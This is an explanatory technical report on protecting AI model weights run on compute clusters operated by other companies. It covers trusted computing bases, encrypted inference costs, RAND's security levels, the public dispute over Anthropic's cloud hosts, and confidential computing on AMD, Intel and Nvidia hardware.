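# What an AI lab must trust when another company runs its compute cluster

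## Trusted computing bases and why model weights are exposed in use

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts, billions of them in a large model. The companies that develop such models (labs) often run them on computers owned by another company (the operator), which may be a cloud provider, a specialist GPU cloud or a managed data center. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that training a model is very expensive, while someone who steals the weights needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run it.

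Some of the operator's hardware, software and staff can reach the weights whatever the lab does. They belong to the trusted computing base (TCB), which is every component whose failure or malicious behavior could break a stated security property. Here, that property is the secrecy of the weights.

### The trusted computing base

The idea of a trusted computing base is older than the term. In 1972 James P. Anderson wrote a planning study for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different clearances to share one computer. He proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks programs' attempts to access data. It had to resist tampering, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The last requirement is the hardest to meet on a modern server.

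The US Department of Defense's 1983 evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, defined the trusted computing base (TCB) as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms that enforce a security policy. For its stricter classes, it also required designers to leave out any code that enforcement did not need. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992), by Butler Lampson, Martín Abadi and two colleagues, defines the TCB as the small part of a system that security depends on, as opposed to the much larger part that can misbehave without doing harm. By this definition, a lab does not need to trust a component if the weights would stay secret even if that component were fully malicious.

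*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, defines a trusted element as one that another element relies on for critical requirements, and a trustworthy element as one that deserves that reliance. A management chip that nobody has examined is trusted if it can read the weights. An audit may show that the chip is trustworthy, but the chip stays in the TCB because the lab still relies on it. The lab's residual trust is whatever it must still rely on after taking every measure open to it.

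Defining a TCB requires first naming a security property and an adversary. For example, a storage server might hold an encrypted copy of the weights while the lab keeps the key elsewhere. The server is outside the TCB for secrecy, because a thief who copies the whole disk gets only ciphertext. It is inside the TCB for availability, because it can delete the file. It is also inside for integrity, unless the lab's software verifies the file when loading it. Whole classes of machine also differ in which properties they can provide. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) finds that a blockchain offers integrity and very high availability but no secrecy of its own, while hardware that isolates a program can offer secrecy and integrity. Such hardware cannot guarantee availability, because the operator can still cut the power.

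The adversary matters just as much. A lab that fears only the cloud's other customers can trust the operator's technicians, but one that fears an intelligence service that could bribe or coerce those technicians needs to reexamine everything they can access.

Keeping the weights secret depends partly on integrity. An attacker who cannot read the weights but can alter the program that loads them can make that program send them out. The TCB for secrecy therefore also includes anything that can change the program unnoticed.

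### Why encryption stops short of the computation

A lab can encrypt weights on disk and on the network, and both are routine. Neither helps at the moment of use. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying a matrix of weights W by a vector x of intermediate values, and each output is a sum:

y_i = Σ_j W_ij · x_j

The circuit that computes this sum needs the actual values W_ij, because arithmetic on numbers encrypted with an ordinary cipher gives meaningless results. Running a model therefore requires full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI lab Anthropic. In a dense model, nearly every weight is used to produce every token (a word or piece of a word), so the unencrypted weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the service runs.

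### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption could in principle close this gap completely. It allows arithmetic on encrypted data, so multiplying an encrypted W by an encrypted x and decrypting the result gives Wx. A lab could then keep the key on its own premises and send only encrypted weights to the operator. It would not need to trust any chip in the operator's building for secrecy. The lab would still depend on the mathematics and on its own machine that holds the key, and it would need another way to check that the answers were correct.

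Recent work on language models mostly uses a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and supports approximate addition and multiplication. A ciphertext allows only a limited number of successive multiplications before a slow operation called bootstrapping is needed to allow more. Functions that addition and multiplication can't compute exactly, such as the softmax in each attention layer, must be approximated with polynomials or iterative methods.

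Encrypted inference is getting faster quickly but is still very slow. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366.4 seconds to run a 128-token input through Llama-3-8B, a small model by current standards, on one Nvidia H100 GPU. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds for 128 encrypted tokens on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times cover only processing the prompt. For generating the answer, *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports a little under 100 seconds per output token for the same model on a GPU, and *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) improves on Cachemir by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1.

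A harder variant encrypts the whole generation loop, so the server picks each token without seeing it and the user can go offline. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) reports that running GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, on an H100 took 4,630 seconds for the prompt and then 544 seconds for each generated token.

For comparison, Llama-3-8B takes up about 16 GB in 16-bit form. An H100 can read that much from its memory in about 5 milliseconds, which is roughly the minimum time needed to produce one token without encryption. The encrypted versions are roughly ten thousand times slower.

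A bigger problem for a lab is that most of this work is designed to hide a user's prompt from the company that runs the model. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public. Cachemir keeps the weights secret from the user, but the server holds them in plaintext. *Beyond Latency* (2026), a comparison of cryptographic methods for private machine learning, describes the same arrangement. A lab that rents its server needs to hide the weights from the server. It cannot simply encrypt the weights and leave the prompt readable, because the first encrypted layer produces encrypted output, and from the second layer on, every multiplication is between two ciphertexts.

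Xu, Kannan and Prasanna (2025), in *FAME*, consider this case, including a model provider that uploads an encrypted model to someone else's cloud. Multiplying two encrypted 64 × 64 matrices can take tens of seconds on a CPU, which they put at about 1,000 times slower than the plaintext operation. That figure seems to understate the slowdown, since the plaintext product takes 262,144 multiplications, which a current processor can do in well under a millisecond. Their accelerator, built on a reprogrammable chip, is on average 221 times faster than the CPU versions, but a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix in Llama-3-8B contains 4,096 blocks of 64 × 64. Encryption also increases storage. Even at their smallest settings, which they consider of limited practical use, a 64 × 64 matrix occupies 0.43 MB encrypted, compared with 8 kB in 16-bit form.

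Multi-party computation, which splits a secret among several servers, needs less computation than homomorphic encryption. But it requires heavy traffic between the parties and, in many designs, a promise that they will not collude, which is awkward to ask of competing clouds. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that homomorphic encryption was too immature for inference at scale, and the 2026 measurements do not change that conclusion for a lab's weights. For now, the TCB must still include the hardware that does the multiplication.

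### The layers of a hosted GPU server

The plaintext therefore sits on a machine with many layers, and someone controls each of them. The lowest layer consists of the chips. A CPU runs the general software and GPUs do the matrix arithmetic, each with its own memory. Firmware, the code stored on the board and inside its devices, starts the hardware before any operating system loads, and parts of it keep running afterwards. The server also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets the operator turn the server on or off, monitor it and rewrite its firmware remotely.

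The hypervisor sits above these. It divides one physical server into virtual machines and controls their memory. Each virtual machine runs a guest operating system and an inference program that loads the weights. A scheduler assigns jobs to the cluster's servers. The control plane creates, places, configures and deletes virtual machines, and controls who may do so. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that control plane administrators can duplicate a virtual machine or rewrite its security policy even where they cannot log in to it.

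A lower layer can generally override the ones above it, so securing the guest system alone is not enough. The control plane is an exception because it sits on top and has no direct access to memory, yet it sends commands to the layers below.

How much of this the operator runs depends on the form of hosting. In colocation the lab puts its own servers in the operator's building. In bare-metal rental it gets a whole physical server with no hypervisor of the operator's on it. Under managed inference, as in Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, the operator runs the serving software too and offers the model through an interface. Contracts vary, but the usual division looks like this:

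| Layer | Colocation | Bare-metal rental | Virtual machines | Managed inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power, physical access | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Choice and purchase of chips | Lab | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Firmware and BMC | Lab | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Hypervisor | None, or lab | None, or lab | Operator | Operator |
| Operating system around the model | Lab | Lab | Lab | Operator |
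| Scheduler | Lab | Lab or operator | Lab or operator | Operator |
| Control plane | Lab | Operator | Operator | Operator |

A lab can run a layer without having made it. A lab that colocates its own servers still runs firmware it did not write on chips it did not design, and the operator's staff can still walk up to the rack.

### Trusted execution environments, measurement and attestation

If the weights must be in plaintext somewhere, the lab can try to reduce the number of layers that can read them there. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region that the processor isolates from the host's software and usually encrypts in memory. It can hold a single program or a whole virtual machine. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential VM, and the hypervisor beneath it should not be able to read its contents. GPUs are separate devices, so the protected region has to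 extend to them and to their link with the CPU.

A TEE decrypts data inside its protected region, as the draft by Bartock and colleagues explains, and the arithmetic there runs on plaintext. The TEE changes who can reach that plaintext. Vendors often describe TEEs as encrypting data in use, and the same draft refers to encryption during processing, but these descriptions overstate the protection.

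A remote lab also needs to know that the TEE is real and contains the right program. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code or configuration, which is recorded at loading and changes if the code does. Attestation is a report of these measurements that the hardware signs and sends to a remote party. The lab compares the report with the values it expects. A key broker, the service that guards the key to the weights, releases that key into the TEE only if the measurements match. Bartock and colleagues built a prototype like this with an encrypted AI model. They claim only that it significantly reduces the risk from privileged infrastructure software, provided that the platform is patched and attestation has confirmed its configuration.

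All of this depends on a root of trust, which is the hardware and signing key that no lower layer verifies. Anyone who extracts the key can sign a false report that leads the lab's broker to release the weights to an unprotected machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore list requirements for the service provider that include guaranteeing that the key has not leaked and that the hardware measures correctly. The TCB also includes the program inside the TEE. If that program has a flaw that leaks weights, attestation will not detect it, because attestation only confirms that the program is the one the lab approved.

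### RAND's five security levels

How much residual trust a lab can accept depends on which attackers it expects. RAND interviewed 32 experts, sorted 38 ways of stealing weights by which kinds of attacker could carry them out, and derived five security levels. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Examples from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
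| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | A cloud provider's ordinary data center; basic access control |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Encryption in transit; keys in a management system |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Weights reachable only through restricted interfaces |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, when available; four independent security layers |
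| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated network; formal verification of key hardware; eight independent layers |

The operator's role changes as the security level rises. At SL1, a large cloud helps because it brings defenses that a small company would struggle to build. At SL4, RAND no longer treats software assurances or general-purpose hardware as trusted where security is critical.

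Confidential computing, the use of attested TEEs to protect data in use, first appears at that level. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5, the TEE must include protection against physical attack, and the key that encrypts the weights must originate and stay inside it. The code in the TEE must be fixed in advance, signed, and audited to ensure it does not leak the weights. These conditions are slightly at odds with RAND's distrust of general-purpose hardware, since most TEEs on the market are features of general-purpose processors.

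The words "when available" also mattered more in mid-2024, when RAND called the technology nascent and not ready for production. A year later, Pattern Labs and Anthropic listed offerings from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but said these provided only some of the guarantees that a confidential inference service needs.

For SL5, RAND keeps the SL4 measures and adds strict limits on who may supply the hardware, to the point of building it in-house or buying it from an extremely reliable source. It recommends developing machine-learning versions of hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that use a secret key without releasing it. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024 and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker,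 while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND found overwhelming agreement on only two points, one of which was that confidential computing should be the next step.

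## Listing every component and party that can reach the weights

To know what it is trusting, a lab needs a list of everything that can reach the weights. It can build one in four steps:

1. Name the adversary, for example a technician at the operator or a state acting through the operator.
2. Follow the weights from encrypted storage to the GPUs and back to storage, noting each place they pass through.
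3. At each place, ask who can read the data, who can change the code that handles it, and who can obtain the key.
4. Mark each component as removed from trust, checked but still trusted, or trusted outright.

A component marked "removed from trust" is outside the TCB. A component inside the TCB is marked "checked but still trusted" if the lab has evidence about it, such as an attestation report, and "trusted outright" if the lab has only the operator's or vendor's word.

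### Naming the adversary

Several possible adversaries could reach the weights through the operator. A technician can touch the boards, drives and cables but may have no administrator account. An administrator can reconfigure many servers without entering the building. An executive can order both of them to cooperate and have the access logs changed afterwards. An intruder in the operator's network starts with no access but can gain an administrator's powers through stolen passwords or software flaws. A state can bribe or compel any of these people, and may have tampered with the hardware before it arrived.

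Which entries are marked as able to reach the weights depends on the choice of adversary. Suppose one administrator can copy the encrypted model file and another can use the key. Neither can read the weights alone, but an executive who directs both can. A lab that assesses each component and party separately will miss this.

The adversary may be an AI agent. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft numbered SP 800-239, counts autonomous AI agents as insiders, along with people. If an operator lets agents administer its servers, those agents therefore belong on the lab's list of parties that can reach the weights.

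### The dispute over Anthropic's hosts

A public argument in November 2025 showed what happens when a lab leaves this first step unclear. Anthropic has a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy. One of its standards, ASL-3 Security, is meant to protect model weights against most attackers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reproduced the standard's text and announced its first use, for Claude Opus 4.

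The standard covers attackers including "corporate espionage teams". It excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. A footnote also excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Before Anthropic widened the footnote on May 14, 2025, it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

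Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that the standard covered espionage by Anthropic's own cloud hosts. Claude was available in many regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds and had just been announced for Microsoft's, so he inferred that the weights sat in ordinary data centers. He argued that an executive at one of these companies could order a team to take them. The team could gain access to a machine by altering access logs or by steering a new copy of Claude to a server it controlled, and a competent team with physical access could then extract the weights. Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its commitment.

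He thought such a theft was unlikely, estimating about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He objected because Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attacker, whether or not those attackers were likely to try.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, he later added that the May change to the footnote answered the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, and said his main concern at this level of AI capability was individual terrorists or small groups.

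The disagreement was about who counts as an "insider". Habryka took the word to mean Anthropic's employees and at most its contractors. On that reading, someone who works for Amazon or Google is an outsider, and the promise about corporate espionage covers them. Karnofsky took it to mean people with authorized access, whoever employs them, and pointed to a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. On his reading, some people who work for the hosts are sophisticated insiders, whom the standard doesn't cover.

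Habryka estimated that the broad reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that people inside Anthropic would outnumber those outside. He then said he had been thinking of people authorized to access the weights themselves, and wasn't sure why the footnote referred to systems that process them. This weakened his position because, as Habryka pointed out, few data center managers are authorized to access a customer's weights, so most of them would not be sophisticated insiders and the exclusion would not apply to them. Karnofsky guessed that these managers would find the weights quite difficult to extract, but said he was not confident.

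The text seems to favor Habryka. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the exclusion partly by the small number of employees who might be capable of theft. But the footnote's description of access fits a host's administrator exactly. Anthropic also required its hosts to have equivalent controls, including protections against insider threats. Those controls may stop a technician but are much weaker against an executive who can override the people running them.

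Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. Karnofsky had said he would push for the next version to clarify the point, but version 3.4, in force since July 2026, neither mentions cloud hosts nor defines "insider". Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For AI that could automate AI research, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's SL4 and guard against malicious "employees and other insiders". Its suggested measures restrict a company's own employees and contractors, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

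One passage does affect hosts indirectly. It says that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. A cloud company that also develops frontier models could be one of these companies, so a lab following the recommendation might drop that host's executives from its list of adversaries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out its security plans, is public only in redacted form, partly so that attackers learn less about current protections. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge how well the weights are protected on a host's machines.

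A lab can avoid this confusion by listing people in its inventory by employer and by what they can access, without using the word "insider".

### Following the weights

The next step is to trace the weights through the cluster. On an ordinary rented virtual machine, with no TEE, the path looks like this:

| Place | Form of the weights | Who or what can reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted | Storage administrators can copy the file but need the key to read it |
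| Key release | The key itself | Whoever runs the key service, sets its rules or controls the accounts it accepts |
| CPU memory | Plaintext | Hypervisor, host operating system, firmware, and devices that read memory directly |
| PCIe link between CPU and GPU | Plaintext | Switches and other hardware on the link |
| GPU memory | Plaintext | GPU firmware and driver; a later customer if nobody clears the memory |
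| Links between GPUs | Plaintext, when weights cross them | Switches, their firmware and the software that configures them |
| Checkpoints and cached copies | Encrypted only if the lab's software encrypts them | Storage and backup administrators |

Some of these places are easy to overlook. Weights usually pass through CPU memory on their way to the GPUs, and the operating system may keep a copy there after loading. The links between GPUs mostly carry intermediate results while a model is answering users, but weights cross them when one server loads the model from another. In some training setups, weights cross these links constantly because each GPU stores only part of a layer and fetches the rest when needed.

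Checkpoints are copies of a model that the lab saves during training so that it can resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's analysis of gaps in existing standards, describes checkpoints as portable copies of the model and finds that those standards do too little to protect them. A cluster that only answers users does not need training checkpoints, but its software may keep copies of the model on local disks to restart faster.

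The three questions in the third step reveal different components. A lab that asks who can read the data finds the hypervisor but may miss the BMC, which can expose the weights without reading GPU memory itself. The lab finds the BMC by asking who can change the code, because the BMC can replace the firmware that starts the server. An administrator of the key service may never handle the model file or log in to a GPU server, but could still release the key to a machine they choose.

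### A worked count

A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB, which fits on an ordinary solid-state drive. Suppose an operator runs the model on 500 servers with eight GPUs each. Every server holds a full copy split evenly across its GPUs, so each GPU holds 125 GB of weights.

Server designs vary, so the rest of the count depends on assumptions. Suppose each server has two CPUs, one BMC, four switch chips connecting the GPUs, eight network cards and eight drives. Suppose the main board, the BMC, and each GPU, switch chip, network card and drive have one firmware image each. Each server then has 1 + 1 + 8 + 4 + 8 + 8 = 30 firmware images.

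| Item | Per server | 500 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Full plaintext copies in GPU memory | 1 | 500 |
| CPUs | 2 | 1,000 |
| GPUs | 8 | 4,000 |
| BMCs | 1 | 500 |
| Installed firmware images | 30 | 15,000 |

These numbers could easily be higher. If every server also keeps a copy in CPU memory, there are 1,000 plaintext copies. Some eight-GPU servers have a second management controller on the GPU board, and using those servers would double the BMC count.

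If the servers are identical, the 15,000 images could be copies of as few as six programs, which auditors could in principle review. They would still need a way to show that each of the 15,000 chips runs the version they reviewed.

A thief needs only one of the 500 copies. If each server has an independent probability p of a successful theft in a year, the chance that the lab loses its weights is:

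P = 1 − (1 − p)^500

P is about 39% if p is 0.1%, and about 5% if p is 0.01%. Thefts would not be fully independent, since one firmware flaw could expose every server at once, and this dependence makes P lower for the same p. Even so, a risk that looks negligible on one server may be unacceptable across a fleet.

On ordinary virtual machines, the lab must trust everything in the table. If it uses TEEs that cover both CPU and GPU, it should no longer have to trust the 500 hypervisors. The same applies to the drives, which handle only encrypted files, and to the network cards, provided the lab encrypts its traffic inside the TEE. Drives and network cards, which together run 8,000 firmware images, can often read a server's memory directly, but a TEE is designed to block this. If the GPUs also encrypt the traffic between them, the lab can stop trusting the 2,000 switch firmware images too.

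That leaves 5,000 images, one for each GPU, BMC and main board. The lab can check the CPUs and GPUs through signed measurements, but it must still trust them because they handle plaintext. How to mark a BMC or main board depends on whether its firmware can weaken the TEE without changing a measurement that the lab checks. All these marks assume an adversary who works through software. A technician with the right equipment may be able to attack the processor or its memory physically, which would put the hardware within reach of the weights again.

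### Which party is trusted for what

The inventory also needs the companies and people behind the components. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* contains a table of this kind for confidential containers, which are packaged programs running inside a TEE. Shortened, it reads:

| Party | Controls | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, serving code, key policy, approved measurements | Defining the approved program; protecting the model | The customer's infrastructure, data stores or platform logs |
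| Enterprise data owner | Data rules and approved users | Deciding what data may enter and what to log | Plaintext weights, keys or model internals |
| Confidential computing software provider | Container runtime, guest image, attestation and measurement tools | A correct implementation, patches and enforcement of key release | Plaintext weights or customer data |
| Platform operator | Cluster, servers, firmware, network, storage, monitoring | Availability, scheduling and approved operation | Plaintext weights, keys or decrypted memory |
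| Application developer | Gateway, application logic, prompt handling | Authorization and logging under the data owner's rules | Keys or plaintext weights |
| Key-release authority | Expected measurements, release policy, key storage | Enforcing the policy correctly and auditing it | Administration of servers, by default |
| End user | Prompts and files | Supplying authorized inputs | Model internals or administrative control |

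The division is useful, but "not trusted with" is weaker than it sounds. According to Nvidia, people with privileged access should be unable to see the weights "through normal platform control". The design does not protect against physical attacks or side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing. Nor does it protect against a malicious program supplied by the model provider, flaws in the inference code, or a compromised administrator of attestation or key release. Because the operator has physical access to the machines, the lab must still trust it not to use physical or side-channel attacks.

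The table has no row for the companies that make the CPUs and GPUs. A lab has to add them, because they supply the root of trust.

One company can also fill several rows of the table. A cloud provider may operate the servers, supply the guest image and attestation tools, and run the key service. Nvidia's version of the table for confidential VMs allows some of this overlap, because it lets the software provider hold production model keys, but only if that provider explicitly runs a trusted key-release service. When one company has all three roles, its executives can direct all of them, so the table's separation of roles protects the lab much less. The lab can restore some of that protection by running the key broker itself on machines the operator does not control.

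### The management plane

A list of only chips and firmware would leave out the shared systems that control whole fleets of servers. Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data center into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. The management zone contains the systems that configure servers, schedule jobs, manage identities and monitor activity. Baseboard management controllers (BMCs) sit inside the servers but connect to this zone over a separate network and run independently of the server's operating system. Guo and Tomlinson cite known weaknesses that give attackers full remote access to BMCs or a route from the BMC into the server.

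In the worked example, an intruder on that network might reach all 500 BMCs. For this reason, the Foundation for American Innovation calls the management plane a "blast radius multiplier". It recommends treating the plane as Tier-0, a label for systems that control everything else. That means isolating the management networks, hardening the routes to BMCs, monitoring them where possible and vetting firmware suppliers. The lab's inventory should list the management network, the identity system and the scheduler separately, and record how many servers each can reach.

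The Foundation's analysis covers training sites with a single owner and a single tenant, so the organization that needs these measures can carry them out itself. A lab on a rented cluster has to ask the operator to do so, and can usually get no more than evidence that the operator complied. The lab can therefore check the management plane but must still trust it, unless a TEE prevents it from breaching secrecy.

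Guo and Tomlinson also give a reason to add previous customers to the list. An attacker who rents a whole physical server may be able to plant malicious code in its firmware, and such code can survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk. If the operator later rents the same server to a lab, the attacker may still have a way in.

Operators face the same danger from their tenants. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want to protect their data, model owners their weights, and operators their infrastructure from malicious tenants. An operator that let a lab control its BMCs would have to trust the lab not to leave anything behind for the next customer. An operator of shared infrastructure therefore has good reason to keep that control, even if the lab would prefer to have it.

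## Removing the hypervisor and host operating system from trust

Confidential VMs stop the hypervisor and the host operating system from reading the weights by taking away specific powers that a hypervisor normally has.

### What an ordinary hypervisor can do to a guest

The hypervisor controls the guest's memory. The guest operating system keeps tables that translate each program's addresses into what look like physical addresses. A second set of tables, which the hypervisor writes, translates those into real locations in the memory chips. The hypervisor can therefore map any page of the guest's memory into its own address space and read or change it. It can also replace the page with a different one without the guest detecting the swap.

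The hypervisor can also read and change a guest's registers whenever it takes over from the guest. Those registers may hold an encryption key or a few of the model's weights.

The hypervisor also supplies the guest's devices. It can attach a device that reads the guest's memory without going through the CPU, and it can send interrupts, which make the guest stop what it is doing and run a particular piece of its own code.

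These are all normal functions, so an administrator can abuse them without exploiting a software flaw. An attacker who breaks out of another customer's virtual machine into the hypervisor gains the same powers.

### How SEV-SNP and TDX remove those powers

AMD's version of the confidential VM is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), and Intel's is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions). Both give each guest its own memory encryption key. An encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller uses the key to encrypt data written to memory and decrypt data read from it, and the hypervisor never has access to the key.

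Encryption alone is not enough. A hypervisor that cannot read a page could still overwrite it, restore an old copy, or swap two pages to make the guest misbehave. SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that records the owner of every page of physical memory:

1. The hypervisor chooses a free page and asks the CPU to assign it to a guest at a certain guest address. The CPU records the owner and the address in the table and marks the page as not yet accepted.
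2. The guest accepts the page with a special instruction. It keeps track of which addresses it has accepted, so it never accepts two pages for the same one.
3. The CPU checks the table when software uses the page. It blocks writes by the hypervisor, and it blocks the guest's own access if the owner or address does not match.
4. If the hypervisor reassigns the page, the CPU clears the accepted mark. The guest's next access then raises an error instead of returning the substituted data.

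A security processor, which is a small separate core on AMD's chip, creates the keys and measures the guest's initial contents when it starts.

Intel moved the hypervisor's sensitive functions into a small program called the TDX module. Intel signs the module, which runs in a CPU mode that the hypervisor cannot enter freely. The hypervisor must call the module to start a guest, run it or give it memory. The module keeps the translation tables for the guest's private pages and checks that no page is already in use elsewhere. When the guest stops, the module saves and clears the guest's registers before the hypervisor resumes.

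| Power of an ordinary hypervisor | Under SEV-SNP | Under TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Read guest memory | At best gets ciphertext | Gets a fixed value |
| Replace or move pages | Ownership table exposes the change | TDX module controls the tables |
| Read saved registers | CPU encrypts them | TDX module hides them |
| Let a device read private memory | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send interrupts | Possible, with optional limits | Possible, with limits |
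| Stop the guest | Possible | Possible |

The guest still needs disks and a network, so it marks some pages as shared. It encrypts data in private memory, then copies the ciphertext to a shared page, where the device reads it.

A lab using SEV-SNP or TDX can keep its data secret without trusting the hypervisor, but only if the CPU and its security code work correctly, so the CPU, AMD's security processor and Intel's TDX module all remain in the TCB. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) cites eight publications on flaws in SEV-SNP and four on flaws in TDX, and notes that these flaws need prompt firmware and microcode updates. Heckler, an attack published in 2024, used the hypervisor's remaining power to send interrupts to the guest. The interrupts made the guest's own code change a register at the right moment, which let the attacker get past login checks. Another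 attack, Fabricked, targets SEV-SNP through the host's firmware, and attackers can use memory interposers to attack the link between the CPU and its memory.

### Two designs for including the accelerator

SEV-SNP and TDX do not cover the GPU or its PCIe link to the CPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs for including the GPU or another AI accelerator.

In the first, the accelerator has its own TEE. It decrypts ciphertext internally and keeps the plaintext in memory that the host cannot reach. If only the accelerator can obtain the key, the CPU only passes ciphertext along and doesn't need a TEE. Otherwise, the CPU decrypts the weights in its own TEE and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, so the lab has to trust both chips.

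The second design attaches an accelerator without a TEE to the CPU's TEE. Hardware features or the hypervisor ensure that only this TEE can use the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the design is not fully secure, because data travels unencrypted between the CPU and the accelerator. The accelerator's memory must also be isolated and its debugging features disabled. If the hypervisor is what restricts access to the accelerator, the lab must still trust the hypervisor. The same is true of Amazon's Nitro System, which isolates customers using Amazon's own hypervisor and cards.

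### Nvidia's confidential mode

Nvidia uses the first design, with a TEE on both the CPU and the GPU. The company has published few details, so Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed the system. They intercepted communication between Nvidia's software and an H100 and compared it with Nvidia's patents. In outline:

1. The GPU restarts in confidential mode. A security processor inside it checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware before running it.
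2. Hardware firewalls block the CPU and other GPUs from a protected region of GPU memory. They also block the CPU from most of the GPU's control registers.
3. The GPU driver inside the confidential VM negotiates a secret with the GPU. Both sides derive keys from it for commands and data transfers.
4. To load the weights, the VM encrypts them into a shared "bounce buffer", an area of memory that the host can read. The GPU copies the ciphertext from there and decrypts it into the protected region.

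The weights then stay in GPU memory in plaintext, although *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes them as encrypted there. The firewalls protect that plaintext from software. The memory is protected from physical probing because it sits inside the GPU's package, and opening the package would probably destroy the chip.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that the CPU must support either TDX or AMD's SEV. It recommends SEV-SNP but does not require it. On AMD CPUs, a lab that wants to stop trusting the hypervisor should insist on SEV-SNP, because older versions of SEV lack the page-ownership table.

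A newer standard, TDISP, lets a GPU join the CPU's TEE directly. The link is then encrypted, and the bounce buffer is no longer needed. The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support TDISP.

### Support at eight GPUs, at rack scale and between servers

Nvidia's GPUs exchange data over a link called NVLink, and its protection differs by hardware generation:

| Generation | Systems | Largest protected group | NVLink traffic |
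|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | HGX H100, HGX H200 | Eight GPUs | Plaintext |
| Blackwell | HGX B200, HGX B300 | Eight GPUs | Encrypted |
| Rubin | Vera Rubin NVL72 | One rack, according to Nvidia | Encrypted, according to Nvidia |

On Hopper, Nvidia offers a "Protected PCIe" mode that places eight GPUs and their four NVLink switches in one confidential VM. It leaves NVLink unencrypted to improve performance, so the switches become part of the TCB. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* limit the mode to air-cooled servers with exactly this layout. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose the NVLink traffic but adds that equipment to decode a proprietary link may be hard to get. This difficulty might deter a technician acting alone, but probably not a well-funded state.

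Blackwell has dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink. The eight-GPU version was not ready at first, but a user in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, reports getting it to work with driver version 590. According to Nvidia's *Release Notes*, its setup for confidential containers requires every GPU on the server to be in confidential mode, and a job that uses several GPUs must have all of them in one VM. So in practice a lab with a large model rents the whole server, which also keeps other customers off it.

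Nvidia claims that Rubin has the first rack-scale TEE, which implies that its earlier racks had no TEE covering the whole rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance close to that of unencrypted systems, but this is a product claim. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that Rubin has entered production. It also lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and Lambda among the clouds adopting Nvidia's confidential computing in general, rather than Rubin's specifically.

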